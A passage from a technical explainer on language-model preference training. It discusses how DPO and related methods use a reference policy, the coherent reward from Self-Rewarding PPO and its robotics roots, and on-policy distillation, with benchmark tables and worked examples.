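| Mistral Instruct | 18.0 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

ORPO never beat DPO here. Liu and colleagues had found something similar. ORPO's published score of 14.7 was higher than that of an earlier DPO model trained with β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 they got from DPO with β = 0.01. SimPO's lead is harder to explain by a poor choice of β for DPO, because Jang and colleagues included β = 0.01 in their search. They did try more settings for SimPO, with 18 combinations of β and γ against three values of β for DPO, and they found SimPO's results very sensitive to γ. Even so, a lead of four to seven points in every setting is strong evidence that DPO's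 reference policy is unnecessary for good chat scores when the training data are fixed.

The same study casts doubt on how much the reference policy protects other abilities. Llama 3 Instruct solved 78.1% of school mathematics problems before preference training, 51.2% after DPO and 56.6% after SimPO. On a general knowledge test, however, its score fell less after DPO (from 62.4% to 58.1%) than after SimPO (to 54.6%).

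In on-policy training, by contrast, removing the KL penalty to the reference policy can lead to over-optimisation. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO's loss, apart from the length division and the margin, follows from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces that penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. They used this objective with an explicit reward model to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty worked well, all three over-optimised. Lower rates fixed this for the smallest and largest models, but every version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model was still no better than the SFT model.

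Their explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts, and so pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus rewards a response more as its probability falls. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd result for the middle-sized model could partly be chance. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented the 1-billion-parameter model from collapsing, which supports the idea that the bonus contributed to the collapse. An anchor matters more in on-policy training because there is no fixed dataset to limit which responses can influence training.

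### Stronger and moving references

If the reference policy limits the trained model, a better reference might improve the results. Liu and colleagues started from the same two SFT models but changed the reference. They used either Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (20.55 on AlpacaEval 2) or the larger Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40).

| Model in training | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
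|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The paper concludes that a stronger reference helps only if it is related to the model in training. The two Mistral models share a base model, while Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3. The Mistral result supports the conclusion well. Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points, on a test of about 800 prompts, is much weaker evidence.

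The gain may also come from imitation instead of a better reward. With a different model as reference, the log-ratios don't start at zero, so the loss pushes the policy towards the reference's relative preferences as well as the annotators'. The larger β is, the closer the policy must come to the reference to reach a low loss. The best β with the helpful references was 1.0, up to a hundred times the best value with the model's own SFT version, and the Mistral model's score ended within half a point of its reference's. When Liu and colleagues used their best DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference and started again from the SFT model, the score rose only from 16.24 to 16.75.

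A developer can also combine references. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) builds on a loss that is a weighted sum of DPO losses, one per reference model, so the developer chooses weights instead of a single reference.

Other methods update the reference during training. Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024, either blends the policy's weights gradually into the reference or replaces the reference with the current policy at intervals. Each replacement resets the implicit reward to zero. In the bee example, two complete rounds at β = 1 with a replacement in between give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. Updating the reference therefore weakens, in stages, the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original reference. To recover the whole reward from the finished model, one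 has to subtract the original reference's log-probabilities, because subtracting those of the latest reference leaves out everything learned before the last update.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO, SimPO and TR-DPO on four models. TR-DPO beat standard DPO on all four, by 1.4 to 7.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. It scored about one point higher than SimPO on the two Llama 3 models and about two points lower on the two Mistral models. Updating the reference policy during training therefore recovers much of the gain that SimPO gets from removing it.

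### Objections to the way DPO uses its reference

Several recent papers argue that the log-ratio form itself handles the reference policy badly. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference policy that is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others. They prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it less than ideal on the good ones. This is because, for almost any preference data, the DPO loss can fall further as the policy moves away from the reference.

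In the bee example, suppose the reference policy is already (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). This matches annotators' preferences exactly, since "Honey and wax" is 2.7 times as probable as "Honey" and annotators prefer it by the same odds. DPO with β = 1 changes the policy to (0.02, 0.12, 0.87), which raises the average reward from 1.58 to 1.85 but makes the policy worse at reproducing the spread of human opinion. Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and the same penalty would make the same change. Like the criticism by Yang and colleagues in the previous section, this is really a criticism of KL-penalised reward maximisation, the objective that DPO inherits.

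More seriously, Hu and colleagues point out that many datasets contain only one labelled pair of responses per prompt, so widening the gap between the two responses' rewards always lowers the DPO loss. The policy that the loss tends towards then doesn't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists staying close to the reference as one of the loss's two objectives, but on such data the loss alone doesn't achieve it.

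Liu and colleagues' experiments show that β and the choice of reference still matter a lot in practice, because training stops long before the limit. Once the gap between a pair's two log-ratios reaches 30, the pair's weight in training has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.43 at β = 0.01. A large β therefore slows the policy's departure from the reference. How far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, so DPO keeps the policy near the reference less reliably than the derivation suggests.

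Hu and colleagues' alternative, EXPO, keeps the anchor and drops the zero point. One version of its loss is

−log( π_θ(y_w|x) / ( π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x) ) ) + β · KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

The first term is the DPO loss with the reference removed and β replaced by 1. The second can be estimated from responses that the reference policy generates, so training needs no samples from the current policy. In tests with three possible responses, EXPO preserved a good reference policy on one prompt while improving a bad one on another, as the theory predicts. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on real preference data, EXPO's answers beat the dataset's target answers more often than DPO's answers did, with GPT-4 as the judge. The lay summary on the *Explicit Preference Optimization* conference page is more cautious, describing the method as matching or surpassing DPO.

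Yuan, Yu and colleagues object that DPO reduces a pair's weight too early when the reference policy favours the worse response, a problem they call "premature satisfaction". Suppose β = 1 and the reference's log-probability for the preferred response is 3 below that of the other. If training narrows the gap to 1, the policy still favours the worse response, but DPO cuts the pair's weight to 0.12 because the policy has improved on the reference by 2. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs, which would keep the weight at 0.73. A stronger reference only partly solves the problem, because even a model already trained with SimPO favoured the worse response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

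With otherwise identical settings, HyPO raised the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly by raw probability from 55.9% to 60.4%, and it won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also reflects a stronger reference policy and an added margin. On the Llama 3 models, HyPO's average lead over DPO was 8.9 points with these additions and 4.7 points without them, so the change to the reference accounts for roughly half of the gain.

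*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) handles the same pairs differently, by adding a penalty on the answer that the reference policy produces when it always takes its most probable next token. The penalty applies as long as the policy gives the worse response a higher probability than the better one.

These fixes have a drawback for anyone who wants the reward as well as the policy. HyPO subtracts the reference's preference on some pairs and ignores it on others, which no single reference model can reproduce. The log-ratio between the finished policy and the original reference is therefore no longer the reward that training fitted. Yuan, Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error when a label is wrong and the reference policy correctly favors the other response.

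Jang and colleagues object more simply that staying close to a poor reference limits the result. Their method, IRPO, replaces the reference with the unknown policy that produced the preferred responses, and also lowers the reward of responses that the policy behind the rejected ones would be likely to write. Neither policy is available, but the method needs only their ratio, which Jang and colleagues estimate by training a classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. If the classifier assigns probability d to a response being preferred, the estimated log-ratio is log( d/(1 − d) ). The classifier scores responses by how much they resemble preferred ones, which makes it close to an explicit reward model, so IRPO removes the reference policy partly by bringing back a separate scorer.

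The results depend on the measure. The next table compares DPO with IRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. The controlled scores correct for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, controlled | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, first dataset | 37.4 / 45.3 | 39.0 / 40.0 | 32.8 / 35.7 | 31.7 / 29.1 |
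| Llama 3 Instruct, second dataset | 46.0 / 51.2 | 46.6 / 48.3 | 36.0 / 37.9 | 30.9 / 29.7 |
| Mistral Base with SFT | 13.6 / 13.7 | 15.1 / 12.9 | 9.3 / 10.8 | 11.5 / 11.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | 22.7 / 38.1 | 25.4 / 28.1 | 19.1 / 21.7 | 23.1 / 18.9 |

(Each cell gives DPO's score, then IRPO's.)

The results in the table give little support to the claim that a poor reference holds DPO back. IRPO wins every raw comparison, but DPO wins all four style-controlled ones. The largest gain in the table, 15.4 points for Mistral Instruct, shrinks to 2.7 after correcting for length. If a weak reference were the main problem, IRPO should help most with Mistral Base, whose SFT model scored only 7.5, but that is the one setting where it falls behind DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. A version of IRPO that divides by length, as SimPO does, reaches 17.8 there, compared with 21.8 for SimPO.

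### The base model or the SFT model as reference

DPO normally uses the SFT model as the reference policy. Using the base model instead changes what the reward measures, because the log-ratio then has two parts:

log( π_θ/π_base ) = log( π_θ/π_SFT ) + log( π_SFT/π_base )

The first part is what preference training changed. The second is everything that supervised fine-tuning changed, including the habit of answering questions instead of continuing them, the layout of a chat reply, its tone and its usual phrases. The second part can easily be larger. In this invented example, preference training has taught the model to favour a plain answer over a padded one:

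| Response | Change in log-probability from SFT | Change from preference training | Score against π_SFT | Score against π_base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | +2 | +1 | 1 | 3 |
| Padded answer in the style of the demonstrations | +8 | −1 | −1 | 7 |

The plain answer scores 2 higher than the padded answer when the reference is the SFT model, and 4 lower when the reference is the base model. Both are valid log-ratio rewards, but only the SFT reference isolates what the model learned from the preference annotations. The base reference suits a developer who wants to reward the combined effect of all training after pretraining, including format and style.

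The choice also affects DPO training. If the policy starts as the SFT model and the reference is the base model, the log-ratios do not start at zero. Fine-tuning has already favoured responses that resemble the demonstrations, so a pair starts with a small weight if the preferred response resembles them more, and a large weight if the rejected one does. The loss also measures departures from a model of web text rather than from the assistant's existing behaviour. When Yuan, Yu and colleagues measured a base model, an SFT model and a SimPO-trained model on the same preference pairs, the stronger references favoured the worse response less often. A base model is therefore likely to produce more of the pairs that DPO stops learning from early. A later section discusses whose base model to subtract when the reward is used to train a different model.

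Developers can use the base model as the reference by accident. To save memory, many fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Training software can then compute the reference policy's probabilities by switching the adapter off instead of loading a second model. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also used an adapter and the developer never merged it into the main weights, switching it off leaves the raw base model. Shamima, in *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward*, warns in the notes to a set of small research models trained with TRL, a widely used library, that this mistake "silently changes every implicit-reward number". The remedy is to merge the SFT adapter into the model before DPO begins. The mistake is easy to detect because the first loss is log 2 on every pair when the policy starts as a copy of its reference, and it won't be if the reference is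 the raw base model.

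## Training on the ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a base model on demonstrations, then use log π_SFT − log π_base as the reward for further training. They call this the coherent reward. Developers who have demonstrations but no preference annotations can use it to train on-policy without a separate source of reward.

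### The method

Training begins with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer then freezes a copy of the base model and a copy of the SFT model, and defines the reward of a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = log π_SFT(y|x) − log π_base(y|x)

The policy starts as another copy of the SFT model. It generates responses to a set of prompts, the two frozen models score each finished response, and PPO updates the policy. The prompts don't need reference answers, so the developer can include prompts that the demonstrations don't cover. This is much of the method's practical appeal, because good answers are expensive to write and prompts are often easy to find.

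The policy receives the whole reward at the token that ends the response. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding each token separately, but abandoned this because responses kept getting longer, as discussed in a later section. The critic starts as a copy of the SFT model and trains alone on 35 batches of 1,024 responses before policy updates begin. The policy's learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning of the Llama model in the main experiment.

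The method is called "self-rewarding" because the reward comes from the model the policy started as. Both models in the ratio stay frozen, so the reward doesn't change as the policy improves.

### Origins in robotics

A robot trained by supervised learning to copy an expert's demonstrations makes a small error, reaches a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, and makes larger errors there. Practising with a reward inferred from the demonstrations can correct this, but if the reward is random at the start, practice first destroys the policy the robot learned by copying. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, avoid this problem by constructing the reward from that policy.

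Their derivation rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, as DPO does. Let q be the policy copied from the demonstrations and p a prior policy, which in their work chooses actions uniformly at random. The reward for taking action a in situation s is

α log( q(a|s) / p(a|s) )

where α is a positive constant. If q is the best policy for some true reward, this log-ratio differs from the true reward only by the change in value from one situation to the next. Adding such changes to a reward doesn't alter which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999. The identity for single tokens in *From r to Q* has the same form.

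When the penalty has p as its anchor and α as its coefficient, q is already the best policy for this reward. Watson and colleagues call this property coherence. Practice then doesn't have to undo anything q has learned, but it also can't improve q, so they set the penalty's coefficient, β, below α. In their experiments, policies diverged when the anchor was the uniform prior, so they used the copied policy as the anchor and kept the uniform prior as the reward's baseline.

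The reward should be positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same situations, and zero in situations unlike any in the demonstrations. This encourages a robot that strays to return to familiar situations. The reward is zero in unfamiliar situations only if the copied policy reverts to the prior there. Ordinary neural networks don't do this, so Watson and colleagues designed a special final layer to make the policy revert.

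A small grid world with one starting square, one goal and one forbidden square illustrates the benefit. The copied policy and the expert both scored 1.237. When random "wind" pushed the agent off course, the copied policy scored 0.002, the expert 0.052, and the policy trained on the coherent reward 0.044. On harder tasks, the method depended more on the quality of the copy. It solved some control tasks from a single demonstration, but it failed to learn to fit a nut over a peg from camera images, which the copied policy couldn't do even with plenty of demonstrations.

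The approach has since worked on much larger robot models. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied it to π0.5, a pretrained model that controls robots. They trained a smaller policy to imitate the demonstrations, took the reward from that policy, and averaged its actions with π0.5's. The success rate rose from 14% to 92% on threading and reached at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks, but it barely improved on the sixth, a long assembly task. Training π0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations beat this approach only on that task.

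### What carries over to language models

The coherence argument still applies exactly, because the best policy for the reward log π_SFT − log π_base is π_SFT when π_base is the anchor and β = 1. The rest of the argument applies less well to this reward.

Watson and colleagues subtract a uniform prior, so their reward is in effect the copied policy's raw log-probability. Zhang and colleagues instead subtract the base model's log-probability, which matters for text, for the reasons in the previous section.

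In robotics, the reward is designed to be zero on inputs unlike the demonstrations. This guarantee doesn't hold for language models, because fine-tuning changes weights that the network uses for all text, so π_SFT still differs from π_base on unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues rely on this difference because they need the reward to be informative on new prompts. However, the reward may be large on those prompts even when that isn't justified.

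Practice also teaches a robot things that the demonstrations didn't contain, such as what happens after it drops a part. But when a language model answers a single prompt, choosing a token only adds that token to the text. The coherent reward is computed entirely from the two frozen models, and its best policy is a fixed function of their probabilities and the anchor's. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding that policy when there are too many responses to list. Any improvement must come from applying what the model learned in fine-tuning to more prompts and to text it wrote itself.

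Zhang and colleagues also leave out two safeguards. Watson and colleagues penalise the copied policy for moving away from the prior while it learns from the demonstrations, and they suggest adjusting the reward during practice so that the policy can't exploit the reward's errors. Zhang and colleagues use ordinary supervised fine-tuning and keep the reward fixed.

### Going past the fine-tuned model

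By the formula for the best policy, the two possible anchors lead to

anchored at π_base: π ∝ π_base · (π_SFT/π_base)^(1/β)

anchored at π_SFT: π ∝ π_SFT · (π_SFT/π_base)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent 1/β is the reward scaling factor, λ.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.5 and 0.5. The first response's probability rose by a factor of 2.5, so its reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. The second response's probability fell to 0.625 times its original value, so its reward is log 0.625, or −0.47. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of the first response over the second by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1.

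Training with π_SFT as the anchor and β = 1 multiplies the odds by 4 once more, so the best policy is (0.8, 0.2). At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 4² = 16, so the best policy is about (0.94, 0.06). The table shows the best policy's probability for the first response.

| β | Anchored at π_base | Anchored at π_SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Let one step be the change in log-probabilities that fine-tuning makes to the base model. The best policy is 1/β steps from the base model when training is anchored at π_base, and 1 + 1/β steps from it when training is anchored at π_SFT. The best policy therefore lies beyond the SFT model in the direction of fine-tuning, unless the anchor is the base model and β is at least 1. In that case, the best policy is the SFT model itself at β = 1 and lies between the base and SFT models at higher values of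 β.

The objective in Zhang and colleagues' paper includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but the paper doesn't identify that model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the SFT model as the typical choice, while *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) allows either a frozen copy of the SFT model or the pretrained base. The SFT model is more likely here because the policy starts from it. With either reference, the best policy is well past the SFT model at the β values Zhang and colleagues use, 0.5 and 0.2. It is three or six steps from the base model if the reference is π_SFT, and two or five if it is π_base.

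The trained policy probably didn't get that far, given its low learning rate. A limit on rewards may also have held it back. The experiments used code based on OpenRLHF, an open-source training toolkit. According to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, which describes a later version, the software by default treats any reward above 10 as 10 and any reward below −10 as −10. The paper doesn't mention such a limit. If a response has 300 tokens, each 10% more probable under the SFT model than under the base model, its coherent reward is about 29. The limit would reduce that to 10, and once most of the policy's responses had reached the limit, the reward would do little to move the policy further.

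Because the formula applies to whole responses, the best policy with π_SFT as the anchor favours openings that lead to text where fine-tuning changed the model a lot. Suppose a response can begin in two ways, and both models give each opening a probability of 0.5. After the first opening, the two models agree on everything that follows. After the second, they differ as in the example, with probabilities of (0.2, 0.8) under the base model and (0.5, 0.5) under the fine-tuned model. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the second opening 61% of the time, even though fine-tuning didn't make it more likely.

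Training on the ratio can lead the policy back to text that resembles good demonstrations, much as the robot returns to familiar situations, if the two models differ most on such text. If they also differ a lot on strange text, training can lead the policy there instead.

### Why this might help, and which mistakes it amplifies

If the SFT model reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour perfectly, training past it would make the imitation worse. In the two-response example, the SFT model already matches demonstrators who choose each response half the time, so a policy of (0.8, 0.2) would imitate them less accurately. But if they choose the first response 80% of the time and fine-tuning stopped halfway, (0.8, 0.2) is exactly right. The argument for the method therefore depends partly on fine-tuning having stopped before the model matched the demonstrators.

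There are reasons to expect that it often does. Developers usually stop after a few passes over the data to avoid overfitting. Fine-tuning also trains the model to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use the model has to continue its own. A model can assign a helpful answer a higher probability than it did before fine-tuning and still rarely produce one, because the first few words it generates tend to lead to a different kind of answer. On-policy training scores the answers the model generates, so it can make those openings less likely.

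Fine-tuning makes a base model more likely to answer questions and follow instructions, and developers may also want to strengthen these tendencies beyond what imitating the demonstrations would produce. The difference between the two models could capture these general tendencies, and training on it could extend them to prompts outside the demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason. They hypothesize that, because the reward comes from the model in training, it registers subtle differences between that model's responses better than an independent reward model would. They don't measure how accurately the coherent reward ranks responses, and it could register small differences but still score the wrong response higher.

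The same mechanism amplifies any mistakes that fine-tuning introduced. The next table gives the share of answers containing a fault, such as a made-up reference, in three hypothetical cases. The last two columns give that share under the best policy with π_SFT as the anchor. The calculation treats all answers with the fault as one response and all other answers as another.

| Effect of fine-tuning on the fault | Base model | SFT model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
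|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces it | 20% | 10% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Introduces it | 1% | 10% | 55% | 93% |

All three SFT models produce the fault equally often, so testing only the SFT model can't distinguish the cases. If fine-tuning was already correcting the fault, training on the ratio makes it rarer still. If the base model produced it equally often, the fault remains, because the subtraction cancels its effect on the reward. But a fault that appears in one demonstration in ten, and that the base model seldom produces, can end up in most of the answers. This can happen when the SFT model has copied its demonstrations accurately, without overfitting, because the extra training amplifies the fault.

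The same problem occurs in robotics, where Scherer and colleagues warn that their method reinforces poor behaviour in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. The coherent reward can't distinguish good changes from bad ones after fine-tuning, but a human reviewer can look for such faults by comparing the base and SFT models' answers before the extra training begins.

### Results with few shared prompts

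Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both already older models when the paper appeared in 2025. They took demonstrations from the Tulu v2 mixture, which has about 326,000 examples from 11 sources. For reinforcement learning, they used prompts from UltraFeedback and ignored its preference annotations. In the main experiment, the SFT model was trained only on Tulu v2, so the prompts in the two stages overlapped little.

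The evaluation used four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each. AlpacaEval, described in the previous section, compares chat answers. The table shows the results for Mistral.

| Mistral 7B | IFEval | GSM8K | GPQA, with / without written reasoning | AlpacaEval, controlled / raw | Average |
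|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.6 | 37.3 | 12.5 / 27.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 21.81 |
| SFT, 2 passes | 42.5 | 46.5 | 23.9 / 26.3 | 9.0 / 4.6 | 29.96 |
| SFT, 6 passes | 39.2 | 29.0 | 16.7 / 29.5 | 9.8 / 5.0 | 24.22 |
| SPIN | 45.1 | 43.0 | 19.9 / 26.6 | 5.8 / 4.3 | 28.29 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 47.6 | 46.9 | 24.3 / 26.6 | 12.5 / 13.2 | 32.43 |

(IFEval scores here use its more lenient marking. The averages also include the strict scores.)

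Self-Rewarding PPO raised the average by 2.47 points over the SFT model it started from. It also beat SPIN, another method that needs only demonstrations. AlpacaEval contributed 1.52 points of the gain and IFEval 0.75, while mathematics and science together added only 0.20. On GPQA with written reasoning, the 0.45-point gain is two more correct answers out of 448. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so Mistral's scores there are weak evidence of its knowledge of science.

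Longer supervised fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score from 46.5 to 29.0, so the gain from Self-Rewarding PPO didn't come simply from training for longer. But four more passes at an ordinary learning rate can change a model much more than reinforcement learning at a very low one. A shorter extension of supervised fine-tuning, at a lower learning rate, would have been a closer comparison.

The largest single gain was Llama's on IFEval.

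| Llama 3 8B | IFEval | GPQA, with / without written reasoning | AlpacaEval, controlled / raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 13.0 / 27.2 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| SFT, 2 passes | 28.4 | 25.7 / 29.7 | 9.5 / 5.0 |
| SFT, 6 passes | 34.8 | 16.7 / 32.1 | 10.4 / 5.3 |
| PPO with a preference reward model | 31.1 | – | – |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 41.5 | 18.3 / 30.1 | 11.9 / 8.0 |

Llama's 13-point gain is hard to dismiss, but it started from an unusually low score. Supervised fine-tuning had raised Mistral's IFEval score by 12 points and Llama's by only 0.1. Self-Rewarding PPO then brought Llama to 41.5, slightly below what Mistral had reached with supervised fine-tuning alone. A better fine-tuning run might therefore have achieved some of the same gain.

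It is also odd that training on the ratio worked so well when fine-tuning, which changes the model in the same direction, had no visible effect on this benchmark. Fine-tuning may have made correct answers more probable, but not probable enough for the model to produce them.

The paper's text describes gains over SFT on every benchmark, but in its results Llama's GPQA score with written reasoning fell from 25.7 to 18.3, or from about 115 correct answers to 82. That is below the score expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to end with an answer that the marking software could recognise. The score without written reasoning rose slightly, so the drop isn't good evidence that the model lost knowledge. It does suggest that training changed how the model presents its answers.

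### The comparison with an explicit reward model

As one baseline, Zhang and colleagues ran PPO on the Llama SFT model with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a public reward model that other researchers had trained on preference annotations. This baseline scored 31.1 on IFEval, more than 10 points below Self-Rewarding PPO. The result would be remarkable if it held generally, because the coherent reward uses no preference data.

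The experiment is too narrow to establish that. It covers one explicit reward model and one policy. The paper reports no GPQA or AlpacaEval scores for this baseline. AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences between chat answers, so a preference reward model would have the best chance of doing well there. IFEval checks compliance with precise instructions, which annotators may weigh less heavily than tone or detail. The baseline also trained for only two episodes, while Self-Rewarding PPO trained for three.

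The two kinds of reward may also differ in scale. Coherent rewards can differ by tens of units between long responses. If an explicit reward model's scores differ by only a few units, the same β keeps the policy much closer to its anchor. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each reward, or compare the two policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The paper lists β settings of 0.2 and 0.5 but doesn't explain how the researchers chose between them for each run.

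### More overlap, and a puzzle about mathematics

Two further experiments varied the overlap between the demonstrations and the prompts used in reinforcement learning. For medium overlap, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Tulu v2 and then on GPT-4's answers to 9,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For diminished overlap, they fine-tuned Mistral further on the same answers plus 40,000 more Tulu v2 examples. Each cell gives the scores before and after Self-Rewarding PPO, and the averages include AlpacaEval.

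| Setting | IFEval | GSM8K | GPQA with written reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium overlap, Mistral | 46.4 → 49.4 | 35.2 → 41.4 | 18.8 → 20.3 | 30.4 → 33.3 |
| Medium overlap, Llama | 31.5 → 45.4 | 47.3 → 53.2 | 20.3 → 20.1 | 30.5 → 35.8 |
| Diminished overlap, Mistral | 47.4 → 48.6 | 27.5 → 30.6 | 15.9 → 19.9 | 26.4 → 28.3 |

Mistral's average rose by 3.0 points with medium overlap, 2.5 with minimum overlap and 1.9 with diminished overlap. The researchers conclude that overlap makes the coherent reward more robust. The small differences fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the SFT models also differed in training amount and starting performance.

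With medium overlap, raw AlpacaEval win rates rose from 16.2% to 21.2% for Mistral and from 14.3% to 23.5% for Llama, but length-corrected scores fell slightly, from 22.6 to 21.7 for Mistral and from 19.7 to 19.2 for Llama. Longer answers would produce this pattern. With minimum overlap, both raw and length-corrected scores rose, so length doesn't account for all of the improvement there.

The mathematics results are harder to explain. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers had lowered GSM8K scores from 37.3 to 35.2 for Mistral and from 50.1 to 47.3 for Llama. Training on the ratio then raised both models' scores above those of their base models. If this training just exaggerated what fine-tuning did, the scores should have fallen further.

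Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to on-policy training countering overfitting. That may be right, but the formula for the best policy doesn't predict it. Under the formula, a model can improve if fine-tuning made correct solutions relatively more probable on many problems while damaging something else, such as the format of the final answer. The policy also stayed much closer to the SFT model than the formula's optimum is, and most of the training prompts were not mathematics problems, so effects that the formula leaves out could dominate. Measuring the coherent reward of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems would help distinguish these explanations.

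The experiments also don't show how much subtracting log π_base adds, because the paper doesn't test log π_SFT alone as the reward. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs. The two models' averages rose in every setting reported, so the whole effect is unlikely to be chance, but gains of a point or less on a single benchmark are weak evidence.

### When the reward is likely to work

Zhang and colleagues say that the base model must be capable enough to generalise to unfamiliar prompts, the demonstrations must be good, and supervised fine-tuning must not overfit them. They give the example of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose coherent reward has trouble with a broad range of prompts. An overfitted model raises the probability of particular wordings from its training data, so the ratio rewards resemblance to those wordings even on prompts where they don't fit.

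These conditions are difficult to check in advance. Watson and colleagues report the same difficulty in robotics, where they list not knowing when a copied policy will provide a usable reward as a limitation of their method. A coherent reward that rises during training doesn't show that the conditions hold, because it comes from the fine-tuning run whose quality is in doubt. To decide when to stop training, a developer needs an outside measure, such as held-out tasks with known answers or people's ratings of a sample of responses.

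## Reading a reward from a model before and after reinforcement learning

The coherent reward compares a model before and after supervised fine-tuning. Developers can also compare a model before and after reinforcement learning and use the resulting log-ratio, which Feng and colleagues call the policy shift, to train another model. The methods that use the policy shift grew out of on-policy distillation, which trains one model on another's probabilities.

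### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, so the student is not trained to continue its own text.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. The training software runs the teacher over the student's text and looks up the probability it gives to each token that the student chose. The token's score is

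log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes the token more probable. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.1, the score is −1.61 and training makes it less probable. The total score, averaged over the student's responses, is −KL(π_θ ‖ π_teacher), which reaches its maximum of zero when the two models match.

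An early token also affects which tokens come later, so the exact gradient adds the scores of all later tokens to each token's own score. Most implementations leave out the later scores, so training only approximates the objective for whole responses.

### The reward inside distillation

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the log-probability of a third model, π_ref:

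E[ log π_teacher − log π_θ ] = E[ log( π_teacher / π_ref ) ] − KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

The right-hand side is KL-penalised reinforcement learning. The reward is the log-ratio of the teacher to the reference policy, and the penalty has the same weight as the reward, so β = 1. The identity holds for any reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability, because log π_ref appears in the reward and the penalty with opposite signs and cancels. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) leaves out the reference and treats log π_teacher as the reward, with a bonus for varied outputs.

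Yang, Liu and colleagues then multiply the reward by the reward scaling factor, λ. As with the coherent reward, the best policy is

π ∝ π_ref · ( π_teacher / π_ref )^λ = π_teacher · ( π_teacher / π_ref )^(λ − 1)

At λ = 1, the last exponent is zero, so the reference drops out and the best policy is the teacher. At λ = 1.25, the best policy goes past the teacher by a quarter of the change from the reference to the teacher, which the researchers call extrapolation. When λ is below 1, the best policy lies between the reference and the teacher.

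In the bee example, let the teacher be the fully trained policy. The table gives the best policy's probabilities for "Nectar", "Honey" and "Honey and wax", in that order, with each of two references.

| λ | Original model as reference | Uniform reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 1.25 | 0.21, 0.37, 0.43 | 0.27, 0.39, 0.34 |
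| 2 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.23, 0.42, 0.35 |

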